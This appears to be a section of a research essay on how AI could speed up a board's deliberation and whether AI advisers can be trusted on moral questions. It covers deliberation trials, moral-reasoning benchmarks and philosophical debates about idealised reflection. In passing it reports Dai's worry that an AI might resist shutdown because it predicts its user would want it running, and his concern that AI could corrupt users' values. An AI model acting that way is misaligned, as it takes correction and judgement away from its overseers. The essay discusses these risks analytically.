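*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help people prepare for a discussion. In the trial, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed a contested policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an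 unrelated video. Discussion quality was about 0.3 standard deviations higher in the chatbot groups than in either of the other conditions. The improvement appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. A language model scored the discussions, and human checks on a sample of messages supported its scores.

Chatbot users changed their minds earlier than the control group. On a seven-point scale, they moved by an average of 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, while the control group moved by 0.24 and then 0.70. Over the whole session the two groups changed by about the same amount. Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot led people to reconsider sooner without shifting their views further. This is encouraging for assisted reflection, because a board might need shorter meetings if its directors have done some of their rethinking in advance. But every group had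 the same time, so the experiment did not test whether a shorter discussion would have been enough. Spending seven minutes on one policy is also very different from a director reconsidering her company's purpose.

AI can also moderate discussions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that hosted more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025. The platform manages a queue of speakers, privately encourages quiet participants to contribute and points them to arguments the group has neglected. Speakers have up to 45 seconds per turn, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), and groups can vote to move to the next topic.

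In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, to meet by video with a human moderator, or to use the platform without a moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. A trial in Nepal had more technical difficulties but produced mostly similar results. The software therefore seems able to replace a moderator, at least when the group only needs to exchange views, not reach agreement.

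This could help a great deal with consultation, because many groups can meet at once. In December 2022 the platform's largest event brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries in 890 separate rooms to discuss bullying in virtual worlds. A typical participant was due to spend five hours in discussion, the same as if there had been only one room. Organisers can also skip the travel, the venue and the training of moderators, which Gelauff and colleagues identify as a bottleneck in preparing such events. But participants lose the meals and coffee breaks where they would have got to know one another, and attendance is less reliable. Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. A board that consults the public this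 way could hear too little from the people most worried about its product.

In the most ambitious systems, AI agents deliberate in people's place. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, built a public website where each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views and joins deliberations on their behalf, often without telling them first. By the time of writing, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Users could inspect and correct everything their agents wrote, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one.

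The opinions also did not always seem to be the users' own. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. This pattern suggests that the language model's own habits influenced the opinions, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people with similar views may have used the site in similar ways.

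Other researchers simulate participants entirely, to test a policy on a model of the population. Low and colleagues think this can help explore hypotheses, but they point out that it cannot establish how any particular person would respond, and that the people simulated cannot correct it. Directors might use such a simulation to anticipate objections. If they used it instead of consulting people, they would be relying on a prediction that nobody outside the company had checked.

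None of these trials measured a saving in calendar time on a real decision. The Habermas Machine researchers compared drafting times, Li and colleagues held the time constant, and the Finnish and Nepalese trials compared opinions. A direct test would give similar groups the same decision, let each stop when it was ready, and compare when they decided and how good their decisions were. Until someone runs such a test, any value of f is a judgement based on indirect evidence.

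### An estimate of f for the board

The table divides the board's ten weeks among the nine steps and shows the part of each step that AI could speed up. The numbers are illustrative guesses for a process in which each step begins when the previous one ends.

| Step | Weeks without AI | AI can speed up, if assisted | AI can speed up, if delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
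| Listing options | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Finding arguments | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Forecasting consequences | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Drafting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Understanding the material | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Changing one's mind | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Settling disagreements | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Consulting others | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **5.5** | **7.5** |

Half a week of fact-gathering stays fixed because some tests can't be sped up. Consultation takes a full week in both columns because outsiders need time to read and reply, no matter who does the board's thinking. The columns differ most in the time spent understanding the material and changing one's mind, where delegation saves time mainly by requiring less of the directors.

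With assisted reflection, f is therefore about 0.55. If AI does its share fifty times faster, the pause shrinks from ten weeks to about 4.6 weeks. With delegated reflection, f is about 0.75 and the pause lasts about 2.7 weeks. Prediction would raise f to about 0.85 if outsiders still spoke for themselves, and to about 0.95 if the AI predicted their views too.

The assisted estimate is most sensitive to the four steps that depend on people, which take half of the ten weeks. If AI saved no time on them, f would fall to 0.4 and the pause would last about six weeks. If AI could speed up half of that work, f would be 0.65 and the pause would last a little over three and a half weeks. To reach an f of 0.8, which is outside this range, the directors would have to hand over much of the thinking that makes the decision theirs.

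A government would probably have a lower f than a company board, because it has to consult more people. At an f of 0.55, its twelve-month deliberation would take about five and a half months. Rivals that doubled every four months would grow 2.6-fold in that time, compared with 1.6-fold during the shorter deliberation at an f of 0.8.

If the board's competitor is one month behind, the assisted pause is too long by about two days. The directors could make up the difference by delegating more of their thinking, or by starting the consultation while their staff are still gathering facts. Starting early would cut the assisted pause to about 4.1 weeks, just under the one-month lead, if outsiders can comment usefully before the test results are in.

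## Testing whether AI advisers are good at questions of value

A board that needs to shorten its pause by two days can hand more of its thinking to AI, but only if the AI is good at the questions the directors paused to consider. Some of these are moral questions, which have no benchmark, so the directors might not notice if the AI answers them badly.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

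Wei Dai, who warned that people with obedient AI would lose races, also doubts that AI will be good at questions of value. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions, then lists the ways he knows of to get them. People could solve the important problems first and build the answers into AI, or they could solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and build that in. AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of idealised people. The world could stop technological progress and reflect for thousands or millions of years. Or AI could stay corrigible and keep its users safe while they work out the philosophy.

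A principal with intent-corrigible AI relies on the last of these. Dai worries that the AI may corrupt its users' values along the way, on purpose or by accident. In a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI has to ask its user about many things, and the questions could distort the user's judgement.

One commenter called the list an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that finding only difficult solutions after a search is useful evidence that a problem is difficult. The evidence is fairly weak here, because hardly anyone was searching. Another commenter asked whether a pretty good future needs so much philosophy, and Dai conceded there was a significant chance that it doesn't. A board deciding on one release needs much less, but it does need an adviser that reasons soundly about the few moral questions the release raises.

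Dai also thinks AI may speed up technology more than philosophy, partly because people understand the methods of science better. Mathematicians have axioms and rules of proof. Solomonoff induction is an idealised mathematical rule for learning from data that favours the simplest explanations consistent with the observations. Nobody has anything comparable for philosophy, so it would be surprising if the same AI techniques worked equally well there.

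The other reason is that philosophical answers are hard to check. An AI that gets its physics wrong will design machines that fail, but an AI with a mistaken idea of fairness can act on it for decades without any experiment going wrong. In this respect a philosophical claim is a little like a chess move. To know that a move is the best one, a player has to consider every reply and every answer to those replies, which is as much work as finding the move. But most knowledge is easier to verify than to discover, and this may be partly true of philosophy too. A director can often recognise a good objection that she would never have thought of, even if she can't be sure that no better one exists.

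Dai has since suggested, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades, judging by progress in fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. When Forethought interviewed him in 2026, the topics included whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. In a comment about pausing AI development, Dai proposes ending a first pause only once people can build aligned AI that is philosophically and strategically competent, which would make later pauses much easier. If he is right, the first pause has to be long, because the advisers that could shorten later pauses won't exist until it ends. A company with a one-month lead cannot provide that first pause by itself.

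### Whether philosophy is a special case

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural science, and points out that mathematics isn't a natural science either. He thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and many mediocre, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, an AI that can learn both biology and mathematics has already learned two fields that differ from each other as much as either differs from philosophy.

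This is a good reply to the claim that philosophy needs some unique faculty, but it does less to solve the problem of checking answers. Automated science is plausible because experiments and proofs expose mistakes, and classing philosophy as a science does not give it experiments. Someone who accepts Williamson's view could still expect a gap to open, because a small difference in pace adds up when everything is moving quickly.

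Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophy should clear up confusions in language, not construct theories. AI systems are already useful for clarifying text, which on his view would count as philosophical skill. Suppose two directors disagree about whether a release is "safe", and an adviser points out that one means safe for customers and the other means safe for everyone. The directors can tell at once whether the adviser has understood them correctly, but they can't use the same check on its advice about what they owe to people who aren't customers.

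*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, addresses the problem of checking more directly. It argues that people know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago looking old. Evolution did not select people for true philosophical beliefs, but it produced a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. AI developers might do better because they can aim for philosophical skill deliberately. Once AI is good at philosophy, progress could be quick because the field needs few physical experiments.

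He thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if it fell short, it would probably get closer to them than people do. He acknowledges that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, so an AI that starts from bad intuitions could end up consistently wrong. His argument supports the hope that philosophically competent AI is possible, but a principal also needs a way to tell whether a particular adviser is competent.

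### Tools for philosophers and careful overseers

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros expect AI to help philosophy about as much as writing did. They count philosophy as progressing when philosophers come to hold more true views or get closer to holding them. They see a good chance that, within a decade, AI tools will find relevant literature, summarise it, and map how positions support or contradict one another. They also describe tools that would simulate an opponent, and tools they consider more speculative, which would translate arguments into formal logic and draw out the consequences.

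The logic tools would check one part of an argument. Suppose an adviser tells the board that releasing the system exposes strangers to a risk they haven't accepted, that exposing people to such a risk is wrong, and that the release is therefore wrong. A program can confirm that the conclusion follows and find words that change meaning between premises. But the directors will probably argue about the second premise, since almost every useful technology exposes strangers to some risk, and no program can settle that dispute by applying rules of inference.

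For this part Clay and Ontiveros rely on philosophers. People would assess whether one claim supports another, and would review the premises submitted to a reasoning system much as journals review papers. They also suggest that thinkers of similar ability who communicate well and have no serious bias are more likely to have found the truth when they come to agree. This is a sensible way to improve philosophy over years, but it returns the checking to people, who work at human speed, so AI can speed up less of the deliberation for a principal in a hurry.

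The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with Dai in the comments on the 2019 post. He was most optimistic about corrigible AI, if enough of the people overseeing it care about getting philosophy right. He saw deliberate corruption of people's values as a problem of incentives that policy might address. He thought overseers who worry about accidental corruption could tell the AI to be careful, and the AI could hold back risky questions until they had worked out together which questions are harmful. He thought they could also work on metaphilosophy together.

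Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't be able to help much either. Shah saw no argument for this. He agreed that technology may well advance faster than philosophy in a world with AI, but it already does, and he thought Dai should have asked whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. Shah guessed that AI might even narrow the gap. He reasoned that philosophy may have more room for improvement, because people are only just capable of it, whereas some animals manage a little technology. He called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

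Shah's comparison is a fair correction to the claim about speed, and it means Dai now has to show that AI makes things worse. But Shah's optimism assumes that overseers can recognise good philosophical help, and he offers no method for doing so. His remedy for risky questions also takes time. If an AI holds back a question until someone has a theory of value corruption, a board with a four-week lead may not be able to wait that long.

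### What AI systems have scored

The most detailed evidence comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Because questions of value have no answer key, they asked experts to rate arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a given objection to it is confused. The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. The experts rated each critique on how central the point it attacked was to the text, how well the attack succeeded, how correct and clear the critique was, and how good it was overall.

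Experts' ratings of the same critique can be very close. Four experts gave overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1 to a critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like.

AI models then rated the same critiques. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques of a text in the wrong order, weighting errors more heavily when the human marks were further apart. Random ratings scored 0.173, and a perfect match would score zero. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080, a little less than half the random error. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 scored 0.152, so models improved a good deal in under two years. Models newer than GPT-5 may well do better still.

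One of the errors involves a text in which a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from two purely factual premises. The premises are that a woman called Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and that Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are never wrong. The conclusion is that Bertie does have this duty.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight. The model had noted that the premise describes a belief, but set this aside in favour of what it called a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches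 a conclusion without much thought. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

The ranking uses Emery Cooper's ratings, so the scores measure agreement with one person. A model that disagreed with her for a good reason would lose marks. A model might also score fairly well just by recognising writing style, because AI-written critiques in the dataset are weak more often than others, and the long ones the researchers wrote are nearly always strong. Cooper and colleagues raise this problem.

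Tests of moral reasoning have produced conflicting results. *MoReBench* (2025) checks a model's reasoning about moral dilemmas against lists of points that a good answer should cover. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), experts wrote 23,018 of these points for 1,000 dilemmas. The paper also reports that the usual scaling laws did not predict which models would do well, and that models favoured particular moral frameworks. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes the pessimistic reading. It presents evidence that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as experts, and that even some small models do well when researchers use better methods to elicit the ability.

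This dispute is partly about whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a poor prompt. A principal doesn't have to settle that in general. If the score depends so much on how people ask, the board should test its adviser with the prompts its directors will use.

The dispute also leaves open what a high score would mean. For *MoReBench*, two experts judged separately whether responses from three models met each criterion. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but it is easier to agree on whether an answer covers a point than on how much the point should count. An AI grader then does the scoring at scale. The researchers rate possible graders by their worst result across different models and types of question, because an average could obscure a grader's bias towards a particular model.

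An AI adviser may agree with experts because it is competent or because it imitates them, and there is some reason to take imitation seriously. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) cites studies in which non-specialist readers found GPT-3's writing comparable to that of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Yet its successor, GPT-3.5, scored 0.158 on Cooper and colleagues' ranking test, a score that is hard to distinguish from chance. A system can apparently write like a philosopher well before it can tell a good objection from a bad one. Readers' impressions are therefore poor evidence of an adviser's competence, and so is the finding, cited in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, that an AI model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

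It is easier to test whether an AI can apply a moral view that someone else has chosen. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the fact that judges with different ideas of what law is can decide differently from the same statutes and precedents. Separate tasks test whether a model understands a legal philosophy and whether it can apply it. A board could do something similar by writing down its principles and checking whether the adviser applies them as the directors would. A good result would support using the AI to work out what those principles imply, but it would provide little evidence about whether the principles are good, which is what the directors are supposed to reflect on.

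Mathematics is a useful comparison because a program called a proof checker can check formal proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Developers can therefore have an AI attempt a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass, without a mathematician reading them. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but this takes much less work than checking the proof. Cooper and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have improved rapidly in mathematics and coding.

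The same extended reasoning hardly helped with philosophical arguments. It moved Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this ability mainly on problems with checkable answers and that it doesn't carry over. The result covers 2025 models and one kind of task, so it doesn't establish a lasting limit. But it supports Dai's suspicion that methods that work where answers are checkable may work less well elsewhere, and it means that a model's mathematical record is weak evidence about its moral judgement.

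### Tests that a principal could run

A board can test its own adviser without waiting for researchers to agree. The simplest test is to reword a question and see whether the adviser's answer changes. The directors' staff could write the release question in twenty ways, reversing the order of the options, describing the same risk as lives lost or lives saved, and swapping the company's name for a competitor's. If the answer changes, something irrelevant is affecting it. Twenty identical answers wouldn't rule out this problem, because an adviser whose answer changes on 14% of rewordings would still answer all twenty the same way about one time in twenty.

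An adviser that recommends delay whatever it reads would easily pass this test, because it never contradicts itself. The staff should therefore also change facts that ought to matter, such as making the possible harm ten times larger or easy to reverse, and see whether the advice changes in a sensible direction. An adviser that passes both tests has a stable view that responds to reasons. Good judgement requires this, but an adviser can pass both tests and still be consistently wrong.

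The board could next ask the adviser for the best case for releasing the system and the best case against. People who hold each view should then judge, without knowing who wrote which version, whether the adviser stated their side as well as they could. A weak case for one side would suggest a bias or a gap in the adviser's understanding. An adviser that argues both sides well would be a valuable research assistant, but it might not be able to tell which case is better, and it could also argue the board into either position. The board could partly address this by borrowing from Cooper and colleagues and mixing flawed arguments with sound ones, including some flaws that sound like famous fallacies, to see whether the adviser can tell them apart.

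Agreement between advisers looks like stronger evidence, though its strength depends on how independent they are. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting different models on the subjects where they agree. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. Now suppose that on half of all questions, all three repeat a view they absorbed from the same books and websites, which is also right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent on the other half. A unanimous answer is then right only about 76% of the time, which is little better than asking one adviser.

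Separately trained advisers are probably closer to the second case, since their developers use much of the same text and often similar methods. The board could ask for advisers with different training data, but it would struggle to verify how different the data were. Clay and Ontiveros's condition of agreement for the right reasons suggests comparing the advisers' arguments as well. If the advisers reach the same answer by incompatible arguments, at least one of those arguments is wrong, and the agreement deserves less trust. Disagreement is easier to use, because the directors can spend their own time on the questions that divide the advisers.

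The most ambitious test would check whether a model can correct a past moral error. Developers would train it only on texts written before, say, 1750, when many educated people accepted slavery, and ask it whether slavery was permissible. A model that merely repeated its sources would tend to give the majority view, but one that reasoned well might find that the usual defences of slavery conflicted with principles the same writers held elsewhere. If the model concluded by sound arguments that slavery was wrong, that would be some of the best evidence available that AI can improve on the moral opinions in its training data.

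The test has several weaknesses. Slavery already had critics in 1750, so a model that condemns it might only be repeating a minority view. Editors' notes and misdated books could let later opinions into the training text. A model trained on so much less text would also be a poor stand-in for the adviser the board wants to use. There are few clear cases, and picking only those where reformers turned out to be right would reward a model that sides with every reformer. A fair test would include causes such as eugenics, which many people in the early twentieth century considered progressive. People today also mark the answers, so anyone who suspects that values drift over generations without improving would say that the test only measures agreement with the present.

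Carl Shulman's proposal, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, would test AIs' methods of reasoning rather than their moral answers. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways, so that one might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to simple theories. They would compare the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to whichever did best. This would rule out methods that fail on checkable questions. But the best method for forecasting elections may not be the best for ethics, where a good answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Dai doubts that success in one domain transfers to the other, and a test on checkable questions can't confirm that it does.

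All of this assumes people can tell when an answer is good. For advisers that are better at philosophy than any person, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers assess the first generation of AIs on the quality of their reasoning, those AIs assess the next generation, and so on. This relies on assessors recognising better philosophy than they can produce, as a student can when reading a great philosopher's book. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that this works well enough. Small errors could also accumulate. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving good judgement, ten in a row would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

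No test can include a question that nobody has thought of. Dai calls crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed "illegible problems", and a board could overlook such a problem in its tests for the same reason it overlooks the problem in its decision. To allow for this, the board can ask advisers what the question leaves out and have people judge the suggestions.

Testing also takes time. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed five to fifteen minutes for each short critique. At that rate, two experts marking a hundred critiques each would spend 17 to 50 hours in total. They could fit this in before a pause, but it would be hard to find the time during a short one. The board would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever it changed models.

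On present evidence, AI is more reliable at finding arguments than at deciding between them. The board could therefore delegate research, forecasting, drafting and the search for options and arguments to AI, and its directors could use AI only as an assistant when they work to understand the material, reconsider their views and settle disagreements. On the earlier estimates, this gives an f of 0.6 and a pause of about 4.1 weeks, a day or two shorter than the one-month lead.

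## Judging whether fast reflection is still the principal's own

Even if the AI advisers pass every test and give excellent advice on moral questions, the directors could end up announcing the advisers' view rather than their own. An AI that obeys the directors would then in effect be obeying another AI.

Philosophers have another reason to care whose view it is. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) describes the appeal of thinking that what is good for a person depends on something in that person. If it didn't, she could reasonably ask why she should care about it. A director who wakes up to a finished moral position could ask the same about that position.

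### Four standards

A board could judge whether a conclusion is its own in at least four ways.

The most demanding standard is understanding. A director meets it if she can explain the decision and apply the same reasons to a case the AI never mentioned, such as a flaw that threatens hospitals when the report discussed only banks. She needs to know what she is committing herself to and what would change her mind, but she doesn't need a philosophical defence of every value she holds, which few people could give.

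Another standard is whether the principal could have rejected the conclusion. Besides a vote, she needs time to object, an alternative to vote for, and some idea of what a mistake would look like.

A conclusion passes the test of continued endorsement if the director still accepts it a month later, when she knows how she came to hold it. She might drop it if she learned that the adviser had left out the best argument against it.

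The easiest standard to meet is that the principal chose the procedure. For example, a board might agree in advance to let a debate between AI systems settle a question, then accept the result as two firms would accept an arbitrator's ruling.

Each of these can fail on its own. A director can fully understand an argument without believing it. People who join a cult may endorse its teachings for decades. If a board decides by tossing a coin, the directors are responsible for the decision, but it doesn't reflect their opinion.

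The coin toss separates authority from conviction. A board that chose the procedure and could have refused the result has authorised the decision. It holds the conclusion as a conviction only if the directors also understand and endorse it. The standards therefore give different verdicts on the three ways of using AI:

| Standard | Assisted reflection | Delegated reflection | Predicted reflection |
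|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the reasons | Usually | Only if the directors follow the argument | No, if the AI reports only a verdict |
| Could reject the conclusion | Yes, with enough time | Yes, but poorly if they cannot spot errors | Yes, but with no argument to examine |
| Continues to endorse it | Time will tell | Time will tell, though the endorsement may be mere trust | Probably, after the reflection that the AI predicted |
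| Chose the procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking whether the board chose the procedure doesn't help it decide between the three methods, because all three pass that test. The conflict is sharpest for prediction. If an estimate of what the directors would think after ten years is accurate, they would endorse it in ten years' time but may find it baffling today.

For factual questions, choosing a good procedure seems to be enough. Nobody expects directors to redo the auditors' sums. Questions of value need more, because reflection is supposed to change what the directors themselves care about. If a director can't explain a value at all, or can't apply it to a new case, it has not yet changed how she thinks. For these questions, the board should require that directors understand a conclusion and have a real power to reject it, and should check later whether they still endorse it.

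### Understanding a rationale or scoring it

In the 2019 discussion under Christiano's post, Dai refined the distinction between understandable proposals and evaluable ones, which people can only score. He counted a proposal as understandable if a person ends up grasping the rationale in her own head, however much an AI helps her by answering questions or giving video lectures. He wanted to exclude what he called Chinese Room scenarios, after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Rice also allowed for proposals that people cannot even evaluate.

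Dai guessed that Christiano had evaluable proposals in mind, because an AI limited to understandable actions could not match a rival's subtler strategies. Christiano replied that he didn't use the terms this way and that Dai was comparing designs with different purposes. He mentioned the hypothesis that people with AI help are a reasonable way to capture what someone would prefer on reflection, but he did not treat the two as the same by definition. Dai's point about strategy still holds after this reply, since a principal who insists on understanding everything gives up some good moves.

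Directors who rely on a score for a long recommendation can miss a value judgment within it. Suppose the AI's case for releasing the system has 200 steps, and one of them assumes that a small risk to strangers matters less than a large benefit to customers. If the directors read 20 steps at random, they have a 10% chance of seeing that one. A second AI could score the whole argument, but to score that step it would need either its own view of how much strangers matter or the directors' view, which they may not have formed yet.

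The board can reduce this problem by asking the AI to separate the moral assumptions from the other steps. Most of the 200 steps would probably concern facts, and a score might be enough for those. The directors could then spend their time on the moral assumptions, of which there might be five. But the AI would have to recognise which steps are moral assumptions, and people often disagree about that.

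### What the directors would think on reflection

The best defence of prediction starts from Christiano's idea of a person's actual preferences. He doesn't define them fully, but says he would rather have an AI that satisfies his actual preferences than any other kind. He thinks the best available way to capture them is to ask what he would say after some idealised process of reflection, since any better method could become part of that process. On this view, the directors can learn from an accurate prediction what they already want, in a deeper sense than their votes show.

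Christiano adds serious caveats to this. His reflective self might turn out to be selfish and opposed to his present values, and perhaps no process of reflection gives the right answer.

Dai worried that an AI might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it predicted that she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano answered that people's considered preferences probably include wanting AI they can correct, and that it may be wise to require AI to be correctable even when they don't. Dai added that the AI would have to learn how the user wants to reflect, start from an accurate model of her present state of mind, and model the right person. A board's minutes may be a poor basis for modeling what its directors think, since they record what the directors were willing to say in front of one another.

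Philosophers have debated a similar idea for decades. Because a person's desires can rest on ignorance, several philosophers judge what is good for her by what her fully informed self would advise her to do. A forum post co-written by a user called crazy88 shows why they ask what that self would advise rather than what it would want. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Rosati (1995) calls these Ideal Advisor accounts, and an AI that predicts perfected reflection is an attempt to build such an adviser.

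Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. According to crazy88's post, Sobel's first objection is that a person has many ideal advisers, one for each moment of her life, and they may disagree. Picking one is arbitrary, and averaging their preferences requires a way to compare them.

Two more of Sobel's objections rest on the premises that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. An adviser would then have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very unlike living it, so the adviser might misjudge the lives, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. His last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might see its ordinary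 self much as people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and decide that the ordinary self would be better off dead.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general complaint that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. A director's sense of what she owes to strangers may depend on having been at a stranger's mercy. An adviser without human limits might know this and still not share her concern for strangers.

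In a review, Norlin (1995) summarises two arguments by Rosati. The first is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To appreciate how a blunt person hurts her friends, the adviser must feel for them, but the blunt person may lack that empathy and so have no reason to be moved by the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. The second argument is that the adviser may be incoherent. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, it would have to change its psychology so completely that it had no settled character from which to prefer either.

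Norlin is not fully convinced, because he thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but not that one is impossible. He considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care about their adviser's wishes. He also notes that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. Rosati might accept one who knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati's charge that it ties people to their current motives, even when they want to become someone better. Beaulieu replies by counting a person's ideals among their motives.

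These objections threaten some predictions much more than others. Directors who have deliberated for ten weeks have read the same reports and kept the same friends, so an AI that predicts their view doesn't have to imagine people very different from the current directors. A prediction of what they would think after a thousand years, with far greater intelligence, is open to all the objections that Sobel and Rosati describe.

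crazy88's post also distinguishes defining what is good for someone from estimating it. A definition has to be right in every case, whereas an AI only needs to be accurate enough. The post considers a parliament of simulated versions of a person, taken from different times and lines of development, who vote and bargain. This would combine the competing voices without requiring amnesia. But the members might still look down on ordinary life, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, random selection could fill the parliament with insane members.

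### Experiences that nobody can know in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a related reason to doubt that advice can replace living through something. She calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes what they care about. Having a first child is one of her main examples. A couple can read every study of parents' happiness and still not know what being parents would be like for them. If they have a child, they may come to want different things, so they can't just rely on what they want now. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

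An AI adviser could predict that 80% of similar people are glad they made the choice. That is useful, but they may be glad because the experience changed their standards, so the couple still has to decide whether to give their own future approval any weight.

Paul's argument mostly doesn't apply to the board's release decision, because the directors can learn about attacks on computer networks from reports and will be much the same people afterwards. It has more force for a government deciding whether people may alter their own minds, or what to do with wealth on a scale that nobody has experienced. AI can shorten the research for such a choice, but it cannot give anyone the experience by describing it.

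### When different procedures reach different answers

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took the objection further, arguing that even if advisers could know everything relevant, different ways of reflecting might lead the same person to different values, with nothing to show which way is right. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he can't explain to his smaller self. The larger self says it would be a terrible mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead, and Carlsmith has no obvious way to tell whether the larger self has seen something precious or gone wrong.

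Reading can raise the same problem. Carlsmith describes a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without containing a falsehood or a logical error. An altruist who hears about it might call it brainwashing, but once she has read it, she will think it helped her see more clearly.

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the correct procedure. The first is to rely on information alone, but facts do not settle conflicts between intrinsic values, and the order in which people learn things may affect what they conclude. The second is to use whichever procedure the person currently favours, but she may be torn between several or mistaken about the one she prefers. The third is to use the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, which is circular, like using the best voting system to select the best voting system. People who have gone through a procedure may approve of it,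 but Carlsmith observes that brainwashing can produce the same approval, which is a serious weakness in using continued endorsement as a standard.

The damage may be limited, because Carlsmith allows that many ways of reflecting might reach the same conclusions, and that they may rule out many options even if they don't. For example, few sensible ways of reflecting would lead him to devote his life to eating bricks. He ends by treating his idealised selves as possible advisers and deciding for himself whom to listen to.

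The argument also depends on whether moral questions have answers independent of anyone's attitudes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, relates a comparison by the philosopher David Enoch. Changing the battery in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if moral questions have independent answers, a board can judge a procedure by how well it finds them, and an AI's answer could be right even if no director had thought of it. If they don't, it matters much more whose reflection it is.

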